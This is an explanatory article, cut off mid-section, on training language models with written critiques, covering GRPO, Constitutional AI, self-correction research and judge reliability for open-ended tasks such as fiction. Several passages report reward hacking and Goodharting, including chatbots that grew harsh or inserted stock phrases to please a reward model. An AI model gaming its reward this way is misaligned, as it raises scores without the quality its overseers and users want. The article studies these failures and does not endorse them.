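# Critique-based training and the need for checkable criteria: why it works less well for creative writing and other open-ended tasks

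## How models are trained on critiques

Critique-based training is a family of methods for improving language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A critique is a written comment that names faults or strengths in a model's output and may suggest changes. Critique-based training uses these comments, or revisions that respond to them, to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The critic is sometimes a person but more often a model, which may be the same one that produced the output.

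Researchers have used these methods on mathematics, code, summaries, chatbot safety and fiction, with uneven results. A common explanation is that critiques help only where something other than the critic can show whether they were right. A checkable criterion is a standard that a procedure can apply without relying on the critic's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests. Writing a short story is an open-ended task because many versions are acceptable and no procedure can determine which is best. How much the lack of a checkable criterion matters depends on where critiques enter training and what happens to the wrong ones, and methods differ on both.

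### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities after the initial training on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each answer more probable given its prompt. The model learns to imitate all the answers in the set, including any bad ones.

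In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work. The algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's "advantage", applies to every token in the answer. GRPO keeps updates small with a cap on how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the groups are large because the advantage compares an answer only with others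 for the same prompt.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and two are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This method is still in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes it with a verifier, a program that gives 1 when an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

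The formula accepts scores from any source. Four stories with marks of 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of ten get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Marks of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up small differences. The model therefore learns as much from a difference of a tenth of a point as from a full point, even if the smaller difference is due to chance.

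When there is no answer key, the score usually comes from another model. A judge is a model or person that scores outputs or picks the better of two, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and training uses its prediction as the score. A reward model can also be trained on labels that come from checking whether answers are correct, as in *DeepSeekMath*, which used such a model with GRPO. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure.

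Whatever its source, the score is a single number for a whole answer. Critiques can supply information the score lacks about which line went wrong and what to write instead.

### Training on the revision

In the most direct method, a model writes a draft, a model revises it in response to a critique, and the revision is used for fine-tuning. The task might be to work out how many full bags of 5 rolls a baker can pack after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 59 rolls. It might also be to write a 100-word story about a woman who returns a library book forty years late.

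| Step | Word problem | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 15, so 3 bags. | The librarian waives the fine. A last sentence explains that the woman feels forgiven. |
| Critique | The multiplication is wrong: 7 × 12 is 84. | The last sentence spells out what the scene already shows. Cut it and use the words elsewhere. |
| Revision | 84 − 59 = 25, so 5 bags. | The story ends as the librarian stamps the card. |
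| Training | Make the revision more probable, given the problem alone. | Make the revision more probable, given the prompt alone. |

The same software could run both columns, but they differ in how the critique can be checked. For the rolls, a script compares the revision with the answer key. If the critic had said not to subtract the sold rolls, the revision would have given 16 bags, and the script could have discarded the pair. This check can miss a muddled critique if the revision happens to be correct, but it catches critiques that lead the model to a wrong answer.

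A script can check that the story is 100 words long, but not whether the cut improved it. A second critic might find the new ending abrupt and ask for the woman's feelings back, and the next revision would restore them. Both versions are fluent and the right length. A developer can ask a judge to choose between them, but that adds a third opinion.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, ran this loop on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote feedback on 100 model-written summaries themselves and had the model produce 20 refinements of each. Using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers, they kept the refinement closest to the feedback. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements. Human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, with a standard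 error of 5 points.

A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), found weaker results for the method. Hired annotators wrote feedback on 5,000 summaries, and each comment had to address the summary's most important shortcoming. Choosing refinements by embedding now did no better than choosing at random, and a model that learned from 100 comments did worse than the model that had written the drafts. The team suspects that the results were weaker because the feedback was different. In the first study, the researchers' own comments had often described what the ideal summary should contain, while the annotators' comments were more varied.

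The researchers then changed the selector. They asked a model whether each of the five refinements incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest probability of "Yes". Humans ranked this choice above a random pick from the same five 56.0% of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65.0%, presumably because a longer summary covers more of the post. The researchers kept the model-based selector because it is more general, while choosing by length suits little besides summaries.

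They also measured what the feedback itself contributed. Human evaluators compared several kinds of rewrite with the original draft:

| Rewrite | Preferred to the draft | Fixes the main point of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Asking for a better version without giving feedback produced much of the gain. Feedback added 4.5 points to readers' preference rate, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure. It had a much clearer effect on what the model fixed, close to 19 points.

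The fine-tuned model beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the drafts. Scheurer and colleagues reached about parity, at 50.8%, only after they added a reward model trained on human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. Two annotators agreed on 70.0% of a selection of such comparisons.

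A model's ability to follow a critique is separate from the quality of the critique. The same researchers tested this ability by asking models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence, a task with one correct answer. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time. Models have since become far better at following instructions, so the quality of the critique is now the more interesting question.

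### Constitutional AI and the accuracy of its critiques

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the human critic with the model itself. They wanted to train a chatbot to handle harmful requests well without using human labels for which answers are harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to elicit harmful answers.

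One such prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They gave it a second fixed instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advised against the hacking. The researchers used the original prompt and the new answer as a training example, leaving out the draft and the critique.

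The instructions came in 16 versions, called principles, which together form the "constitution". The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The team then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They describe no step for checking whether a critique was right or for dropping revisions based on wrong critiques.

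Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (weights), and found its critiques sometimes reasonable, but wrote that they "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". An example in their appendix starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The first critique correctly objected that the model had given practical help with a crime, and the first revision advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The second critique called this answer perfect. The third complained that the answer didn't mention that theft is illegal, though it already did. The fourth objected that so much talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the exchange had mentioned children, and the fourth revision removed the references to the law.

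The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers, and most of the improvement came in the first round. To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers also asked for revisions without a critique, and scored both kinds with a reward model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher. For large models, the researchers report no noticeable difference in the text, but in the caption to the same chart they describe the critiqued revisions as "always slightly better". Either way, the benefit shrank as models grew. The researchers also warn that such scores become less reliable at high values, which is the range where good revisions score. They kept the critique step in their main experiments because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

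A likely explanation is that the request for a revision already states the goal. A capable model can remove harmful content without first describing it, and a mistaken critique does little damage when the next instruction gives the right goal. The summary experiment is consistent with this, since rewriting without feedback also produced much of the improvement there. An improved revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique behind it was correct.

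### Training a model to write critiques

A model can also be trained to write critiques. The developer puts the task and a draft into the prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce the critique. For the baker problem, the prompt contains the problem and its faulty solution, and the target is the remark about 7 × 12. For the story, the target is the advice to cut the last sentence.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries by imitating example critiques. The critiques were meant to help people check a model's work, and they did help people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Some of those flaws had been planted deliberately, in summaries that people wrote to mislead. Planting a flaw makes a critique checkable, because whoever planted it knows what a good critique has to mention. Larger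 models wrote more helpful critiques and could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. The measurements also suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into a critique.

Better critiques can feed the revision loop described above, and writing them may also improve the model's own answers. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) applied this idea in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, training models to critique flawed solutions instead of imitating good ones. An erroneous critique does more direct harm here than in Constitutional AI because the model learns to write the error, and no later instruction softens it. A developer with an answer key can discard critiques that call a right answer wrong. For story critiques, which have no answer key, the developer has to trust the critic or find people to read the critiques.

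### Learning to do without the critique

A model that needs criticism to write well is of limited use to someone who wants a good first answer. Some methods therefore show the model critiques during reinforcement learning and train it to do as well without them. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting RL from Text Feedback.

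Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, give a version for mathematical and scientific reasoning that shows the steps well:

1. The model writes seven answers to a question.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, goes through the answers step by step and writes critiques, each ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. The model revises its answers with the critiques in view.
4. One revision joins the seven first attempts, and the selection favours a correct revision if there is one.
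5. The algorithm compares all eight scores and updates the model as though every answer had followed from the question alone.

The last step leaves out the critique. If the seven first attempts all failed and the revision succeeded, the model can learn from a good answer that it wrote with help, whereas ordinary GRPO would have given it nothing to learn from. The method gives extra weight to the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided. It also subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, because earlier work found that the division can bias training.

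The reward in these experiments comes from comparing final answers with a reference. The same comparison is used to check the critic. When GPT-4o's verdict disagrees with it, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o write the critique again, so a critique that called the baker's 3 bags correct would never reach the model. Steps 1 to 3 would run unchanged on the library story. But the story has no reference answer, so there would be no equivalent way to decide which revision is correct in step 4 or to check the critic's verdict. A judge's score can serve both purposes, but if the judge and the critic are the same model, or have the same preferences, the score will tend to confirm the critique.

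### Critiques that end in a score

A critique can also help the judge that writes it. The judge describes what is good and bad about the output before giving a score, which serves as the reward. A reward model that works this way is called a generative reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) adds a step before the critique, in which the model writes principles suited to the case. The model then writes a critique that applies them and gives a score. Running the judge several times and combining the votes gives finer-grained scores.

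For the baker's problem, the judge might write that a solution should multiply correctly, note that 7 × 12 is not 74, and give a low mark. A developer can compare such marks with the answer key to find out how often the judge is right. For the story, the judge might write that a good ending leaves something unsaid and give the revision 8 out of 10. On another run, it might write that a very short story needs emotional resolution and give the same text a 5. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of this variation but doesn't correct a preference that all the runs share.

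The model in training receives only the score, not the written critique. Zhang and colleagues object that turning critiques into numbers throws away much of what makes them useful. The written reasoning still leads to a better-considered score and gives people a record to read when the score looks odd.

The second stage of Constitutional AI contains an early example. A judge model compared two answers using one of 16 principles and chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on 182,831 of these choices, along with human choices about helpfulness, then supplied the score for reinforcement learning. In one variant, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. Such reasoning had made larger models markedly better at picking the right answer on a set of 438 test comparisons. But it also made the judge overconfident, so that it gave the option it had argued for a probability close to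 100 percent. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent because the trained chatbot otherwise gave more extreme answers.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbots less harmful than those from the first stage. Too much training, however, led to reward hacking. Some answers to harmful prompts became overly harsh, and others included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" regardless of the question. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and they judged from reading the results that this helped.

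## The argument that reliable critiques need a standard to check against

People who doubt that critiques can do much for fiction usually start from the fact that a script can reject a wrong answer to the baker's problem but not a bad ending to the library story. Their argument depends on what counts as a check and how much damage a critic's mistakes do.

### What makes a criterion checkable

A criterion is checkable when a procedure that meets three conditions can settle whether an output satisfies it. Someone must be able to write the procedure down before seeing the output, anyone who follows it correctly on the same output must reach the same verdict, and no step can depend on the critic's opinion of the output.

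Checkability is therefore a property of each criterion, and a task usually has several. A script can check the length of the library story. A poll can show whether most readers in a given group preferred the new ending, and the critic has no influence over the result. But the poll settles whether the ending is better only if "better" means that those readers prefer it. For any task, the important question is how much of what people want from the output can be checked.

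Being checkable is different from being objective, easy to judge or widely agreed, though people often use these terms interchangeably. Whether a computer program will eventually stop is an objective fact, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle it for every program. A newspaper's rule about commas is pure convention, yet a script can check whether an article follows it.

How easy something is to judge depends on who or what is judging it. A listener knows at once that a joke isn't funny but can't point to a procedure for deciding this. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, can confirm an argument that almost nobody could follow unaided.

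People can also disagree about an answer that can be checked. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant may switch to the last one. In 1990 thousands of people wrote to a magazine columnist insisting that switching makes no difference. Anyone can check this by playing a few hundred rounds, because switching wins about two thirds of the time.

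### From exact answers to overall preference

Standards differ in how much they leave to a judge's discretion. The table starts with those that leave the least.

| Standard | How the check works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A script compares the final answer with a key. | Faulty reasoning can arrive at the right answer. |
| Test suite | A computer runs the program on chosen inputs. | A bug may affect only inputs that no test covers. |
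| Comparison with a reference | A script or judge measures how close the output comes to an expert's answer. | A good answer that differs from the expert's gets a low score. |
| Single rubric item | A judge answers one narrow question about the output. | The question may itself call for taste. |
| Overall preference | A judge picks the better of two outputs. | The whole verdict is an opinion. |

Even a test suite is an imperfect measure of whether a program works, but a checkable criterion can be wrong in individual cases and still push training in the right direction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with test suites that let some real bugs through. In one run, close to half of the reward that slipped past the tests went to real bugs. The suites still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and training did not make the wrong ones more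 common.

Rubric items vary the most in how easily they can be checked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts asking whether medical advice lists all the side effects of a suggested treatment with asking whether a story has a clear plot structure. A judge can check the side effects against a reference work, but two careful readers may disagree about the plot and have no such reference to settle it.

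### Hard cases

A script can check whether a poem follows the sonnet form, but not whether it is any good. With a pronouncing dictionary, the script can count fourteen lines and ten syllables to a line, and it can test the rhymes. The syllable count is uncertain for a few words, such as "fire", which some people say as one syllable and others as two. If a developer rewards a critic only for comments that a script can confirm, the critic will probably learn to comment on details like syllable counts rather than on whether the poem is good.

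A continuity error in a novel is harder to find than to confirm. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the next. If a critique quotes both passages, anyone can look them up. Calling the contradiction a fault takes more judgement, since an author may want a narrator who misremembers. A long novel has many more such facts to check than a 100-word story, though few of them concern style.

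A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, but whether the proof is ugly is a matter of taste, apart from crude measures such as length. If someone rewrites the proof in response to a complaint about its style, the checker can confirm that the tidier version is still correct. Checking one criterion can therefore limit the damage from unchecked critiques about another.

Many different programs can sort a list correctly, and a good test suite accepts all of them. A task is therefore not open-ended just because it has many acceptable outputs. Reitich (2026) similarly argues in *Correction and Corruption* that measuring the effects of revision requires a rule that people can audit, but not a unique correct output.

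### The premises

The argument against relying on critiques for open-ended tasks has five steps:

1. Critiques help only if acting on them improves outputs on average.
2. Critics are wrong often enough that developers have to filter out bad advice.
3. Filtering requires a test that is independent of the critic.
4. Checkable tasks supply such a test, while open-ended tasks supply only another opinion.
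5. On open-ended tasks, mistaken critiques therefore survive, and training amplifies them.

When a developer fine-tunes a model on revisions, they clearly need to be better on average than the originals, because the model imitates whatever they contain. In reinforcement learning, a bad revision can still be useful, because the model learns from a low score to avoid it, but this works only if the score is right.

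A critic that is the same model as the writer may approve the mistakes it is supposed to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the same error when it appears to be someone else's. Most models had a blind spot for their own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the average rate of this blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that answer without long reasoning first.

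The blind spot depends partly on prompting. *Self-Correction Bench* found that adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models had often been able to find the error but had not used that ability. Developers can make critiques somewhat more independent without an answer key.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback. It found no study showing that self-correction worked in general tasks when a model was only prompted to criticise itself. Self-correction did work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately. It also worked after large-scale fine-tuning, which suggests that a model can get the outside information it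 needs during training rather than when it corrects itself.

### The effect of one round of critique

The harm from mistaken critiques depends partly on how good the drafts already are. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers are right. A critic flags a share *s* of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. The model revises only the flagged answers. Of the answers it revises, it corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and makes a share *b* of the right ones wrong.

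Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so the share of all answers that go from wrong to right is (1 − *a*)·*s*·*r*. The share that go from right to wrong is *a*·*f*·*b*. The change in accuracy is the difference between them:

change = (1 − *a*)·*s*·*r* − *a*·*f*·*b*

Suppose that *a* = 0.8, *s* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2, and *r* and *b* are both 0.5. For 100 answers, this gives:

| | Wrong drafts | Right drafts |
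|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 80 |
| The critic flags | 12 | 16 |
| Revision changes | 6, which become right | 8, which become wrong |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the critic judges 76 of the 100 answers correctly. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a low rate of false alarms still produces more false alarms than true ones.

Now suppose the developer adds a check that rejects any revision that changes a right answer to a wrong one. The 8 losses disappear and the 6 gains remain, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, even though the critic and the reviser are no better than before.

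Reitich derives the same equation, with *s*·*r* as a single "correction" rate and *f*·*b* as a single "corruption" rate. Revision raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the corruption rate. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. In the example, the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, so the critic helps a model that starts below 75% and harms one that starts above it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) gives a similar calculation using rates measured on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The same correction behaviour would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

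Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared how well models revise their answers with and without an answer key. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 school mathematics problems at first, but only 91.5% after one round of criticizing its own work. When the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising correct answers, it reached 97.5%. Reitich calculates from these totals that revision without the key made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. Revision with the key corrected four wrong answers and made no right ones wrong.

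Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them. This objection matters less in training, where developers use problems with known answers to improve a model's performance on other problems.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that newer models generally become more accurate when they revise their answers without outside feedback. Across its benchmarks, the average relative gain was 47.27% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 26.94% for DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini Pro, which started from higher scores, gained less. The claim that critics do more harm than good is out of date for many reasoning tasks. A reliable check would still help these models, because it would reject revisions that make answers worse and keep those that improve them.

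The difference grows over repeated rounds. If the rates in the example never changed, accuracy would settle at 75% without the check and approach 100% with it. This matches a result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) that accuracy tends to 100% if revision never makes a right answer wrong. In practice the rates do change. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at recognising right answers that stayed in the revision loop, although they still fixed more answers than they broke.

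### When a judge replaces the check

For a story, the developer has to replace the check with a judge who compares each revision with its draft. Suppose half of the revisions are better than their drafts and the judge is right 54% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. Out of 100 revisions, the judge accepts 27 of the 50 better ones and 23 of the 50 worse ones, so 54% of the accepted revisions are improvements.

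Accepting every revision would produce as many losses as gains. The judge's choices produce a net gain of 4 improvements, compared with 50 for a perfect check. The developer could also poll many judges, and if their errors were independent, a majority vote of around 250 such judges would be right about 90% of the time.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what unreliable rewards do to reinforcement learning. The result depends on Youden's index, *J*, which is the rate at which a judge rewards good outputs minus the rate at which it rewards bad ones. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that guesses has a *J* of 0. In their model of GRPO, the share *p* of bad outputs changes at this rate:

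d*p*/d*t* = −η·(*J*/σ)·*p*²·(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is above zero, bad outputs gradually disappear and the judge's errors only slow this down, but if *J* is below zero, bad outputs replace good ones. The researchers confirmed this reversal by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a small Qwen model to write Python programs.

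The 54% judge has a *J* of 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. When half of the outputs are good, the model would learn at 8% of the speed it would with a perfect check, but in theory it would reach the same result.

The theory assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Rad and colleagues note that they may drift as the model changes. Drift is likely if the judge's errors favour the writer's own habits. Suppose that a model likes to end its stories with a moral and that the judge, built on the same model, likes morals too. Of 100 revisions, 50 add or strengthen a moral and 50 remove one, and half of each kind are improvements. The judge might choose like this:

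| Revision | Better ones accepted | Worse ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or strengthens a moral | 21 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Removes a moral | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

The judge is still right 54% of the time, and 27 of the 50 revisions it accepts are still improvements. But 40 of those 50 favour a moral, so the model learns to moralise more. Once most of its drafts moralise heavily, further moralising is likely to spoil a story. Suppose that 30% of the revisions that favour a moral are now improvements, along with 70% of those that remove one. If the judge's leanings stay the same, only 42% of the revisions it accepts would be improvements. Its *J* is now below zero, and more training makes the stories worse. Polling more judges of this kind would not help, because they would all share the preference.

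### The generation-verification gap

A judge can help only if it can pick out outputs that are better than the model's average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap to measure this. Let Q(*f*) be the average true quality of the outputs of a model *f*. A verifier *g* scores each output, and a rule turns the scores into weights, such as 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Applying these weights to the outputs of *f* gives a new distribution, *f*[*g*]. The gap is the difference in average quality:

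gap(*f*, *g*) = Q(*f*[*g*]) − Q(*f*)

When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain by learning from its own selections. The gap is always positive if the weights correlate positively with true quality on every prompt. Because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the difference between the best possible score and the model's average.

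The critic in the earlier example lowered accuracy from 80% to 78% when the model revised the flagged answers. Suppose that the 100 answers are samples for a single problem, and that the developer discards the flagged ones instead. That leaves 64 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so accuracy is 89%. Under this definition, the gap is about 0.09 and the relative gap about 0.44. A critic can therefore be too unreliable to guide revision and still be useful for selection. But selection works only if the model already produces some good outputs, whereas revision can produce something new.

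A checkable criterion does not guarantee that a model will gain from verifying its own answers. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on trivia questions, which are easy to mark with an answer key. The largest model answered 41.45% correctly, but every model gained less than one percentage point from its own verification. A model that doesn't know a fact is no better at recognising it than at producing it. A script can check small sudoku puzzles with a few simple rules, but the smaller models could not, and only the largest models gained. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model went from 8.82% to about 26%.

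The gap also grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator improved, because a better writer's errors are harder to spot. A critic that is good enough for a model's current drafts may therefore be too weak once that model improves.

Motwani and colleagues apply the idea to stories. They define a model's generative ability as the expected quality of one output, and its self-verification ability as the expected quality of the output it selects from *N* attempts. A gap exists if the selected output has higher expected quality for some *N*. In their tests, a Qwen model compared its own short stories in pairs and selected the one that won most often. The selected story beat single attempts more than half the time even when *N* was 2. The advantage grew with *N* and was larger for the model with 8 billion parameters than for the one with 4 billion.

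To measure the gap, the researchers needed a measure of true quality, and they used another model, GPT-5.2, to provide it. For a mathematics problem, they could have used the answer key. The small model's choices agreed with GPT-5.2's more often than expected by chance, but this is evidence of a gap in quality only to the extent that GPT-5.2 recognises good fiction.

For a choice between two outputs, they prove that the gap equals μ × ν, where μ is the average difference in quality between the outputs and ν is the judge's accuracy minus one half. The accuracy measure gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge who is right 54% of the time yields a gap of 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, while a perfect judge would yield 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For a small training step with rewards from pairwise comparisons, the expected improvement is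 proportional to the gap.

Training can therefore stall because the outputs become equal in quality or because the judge can no longer tell them apart. It can also make the model worse if the judge comes to prefer worse outputs, as in the example of the morals. Motwani and colleagues call this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

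### What a critique adds to a verdict

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three ways of getting an answer from a model. The generator level, G, is the quality of an average answer. The discriminator level, D, is the quality of the answer the model picks from two as less likely to contain flaws. The critique level, C, is the quality of the answer picked from two because the model's critiques identify a less severe flaw in it, with humans deciding whether each critique is valid. On synthetic tasks, a program decided this instead.

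The differences between these levels are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. D and C were both higher than G, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, D was also higher than C, and this difference did not shrink as models grew. The researchers suggest that one reason such a gap may be hard to close is that a model could recognise the style of a person whose summaries often have flaws, and mark a summary down without knowing what is wrong with it.

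D also beat C on a type of logic puzzle that a program can check perfectly, while C beat D on addition and reading comprehension. The pattern therefore does not simply separate checkable tasks from open-ended ones. It still matters for fiction, where a reader often feels that a passage is flat before finding the reason. In such cases, the verdict may be more reliable than the critique that accompanies it.

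Saunders and colleagues also found that revisions based on a critique appeared to be better than revisions made without one, but only when a model chose the most helpful of several critiques. That model had learned from human ratings of helpfulness rather than from an answer key, which summaries don't have. The result is noisy, but it suggests that filtering critiques can help even without a test of correctness.

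Human ratings also have limits. People agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful about 75% of the time, the same rate as for the summaries themselves, so judging the critique was no easier than judging the work. The researchers warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They also doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks, where raters want different things, but suggest that a strong critic could help fit a model to one person's preferences.

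### Reward models and matters of taste

Developers already train models on matters of taste, which seems to refute the argument. A reward model can learn from people's choices without any correct answers, and one such model produced much of the improvement in the summary experiments. Many people who could not write a good story can recognise one, so judging may be easier than writing for stories too. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on its own comparisons between stories, and human judges preferred its writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

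This objection refutes the premise that open-ended tasks supply "only another opinion". A reward model is trained on thousands of choices by people who had no part in writing the critique, which gives it some real independence from the critique. If the aim is to please readers like them, their choices are themselves the standard.

But the reward model only estimates those choices. It learns from outputs that earlier models wrote, and training then pushes the new model towards whatever gets the highest estimates. For example, readers of the Reddit summaries tended to prefer longer ones, so a reward model could learn to reward length for its own sake. A developer can expose such a mistake in mathematics with an answer key, but in fiction has to go back to readers, who may disagree with one another. If the reward model averages their choices, its scores can fail to match any one reader's preferences.

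Reward models are also imprecise tools for checking critiques. To check whether cutting the last sentence of the library story was right, a developer can compare the scores of the two versions. But each score contains some error, which may be larger than the effect of one sentence. This is less of a problem when comparing whole stories, because they differ more. So reward models may improve a model's writing without showing which critiques were correct.

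### A strong claim and a weak claim

Critiques can improve a model without a checkable criterion, contrary to the strong version of the argument. The arithmetic shows that even the 54% judge produces a net gain as long as its errors do not systematically favor worse outputs. Constitutional AI also made chatbots less harmful without an answer key, although the written critiques contributed little in the largest models.

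The weak version holds that without a checkable criterion, gains from training are smaller and harder to measure, and stop sooner. The gains are smaller when judges are less accurate than checks, but this gap narrows as judges improve, so a very good judge of writing could do more for training than a poor test suite.

Unreliable judgements also make improvement harder to measure. Suppose a trained model writes the better story in 60% of comparisons with its predecessor, and readers recognise the better story 70% of the time. The new model then wins only 54% of the votes (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54). By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), a researcher needs about 1,200 votes to detect this advantage, compared with about 190 if a perfect check identified the better story. Bias is worse than noise, because collecting more votes doesn't correct it and only makes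 the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

Song and colleagues found that when models trained on their own verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models took no longer to reach that point. The range of answers also narrowed, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare but correct answers. These experiments used school mathematics, so the cause was the lack of outside information, not anything peculiar to art. An answer key keeps supplying such information as long as the model gets some problems right and others wrong. For fiction, the nearest equivalent is a steady supply of new judgements from readers, which costs far more than running a script.

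The weak claim would be in doubt if training on fiction produced gains as large and lasting as training on mathematics, and readers who had no part in the training confirmed those gains.

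## What a correctness check adds in mathematics and code

Mathematics is a good place to test whether critiques need a correctness check, because developers can train a model without the answer key and then use the key to measure the result. Wang and colleagues did roughly this with Critique Fine-Tuning, which trains a model to critique answers it is given. They didn't filter the critiques, and about a fifth seem to have been inaccurate, but the model still improved a great deal.

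### Training on unfiltered critiques

The researchers took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of the collection is mathematics, and the rest covers subjects including physics, chemistry and business. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and more than half of those in the sample were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, ending in a verdict of right or wrong. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so if more than half were wrong, it must have approved some wrong ones.

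For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a critique *c*, training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

log P(*c* | *x*, *y*; θ)

The model is trained to generate GPT-4o's critique from the question and the answer. At test time it receives only a new question and answers it without writing a critique.

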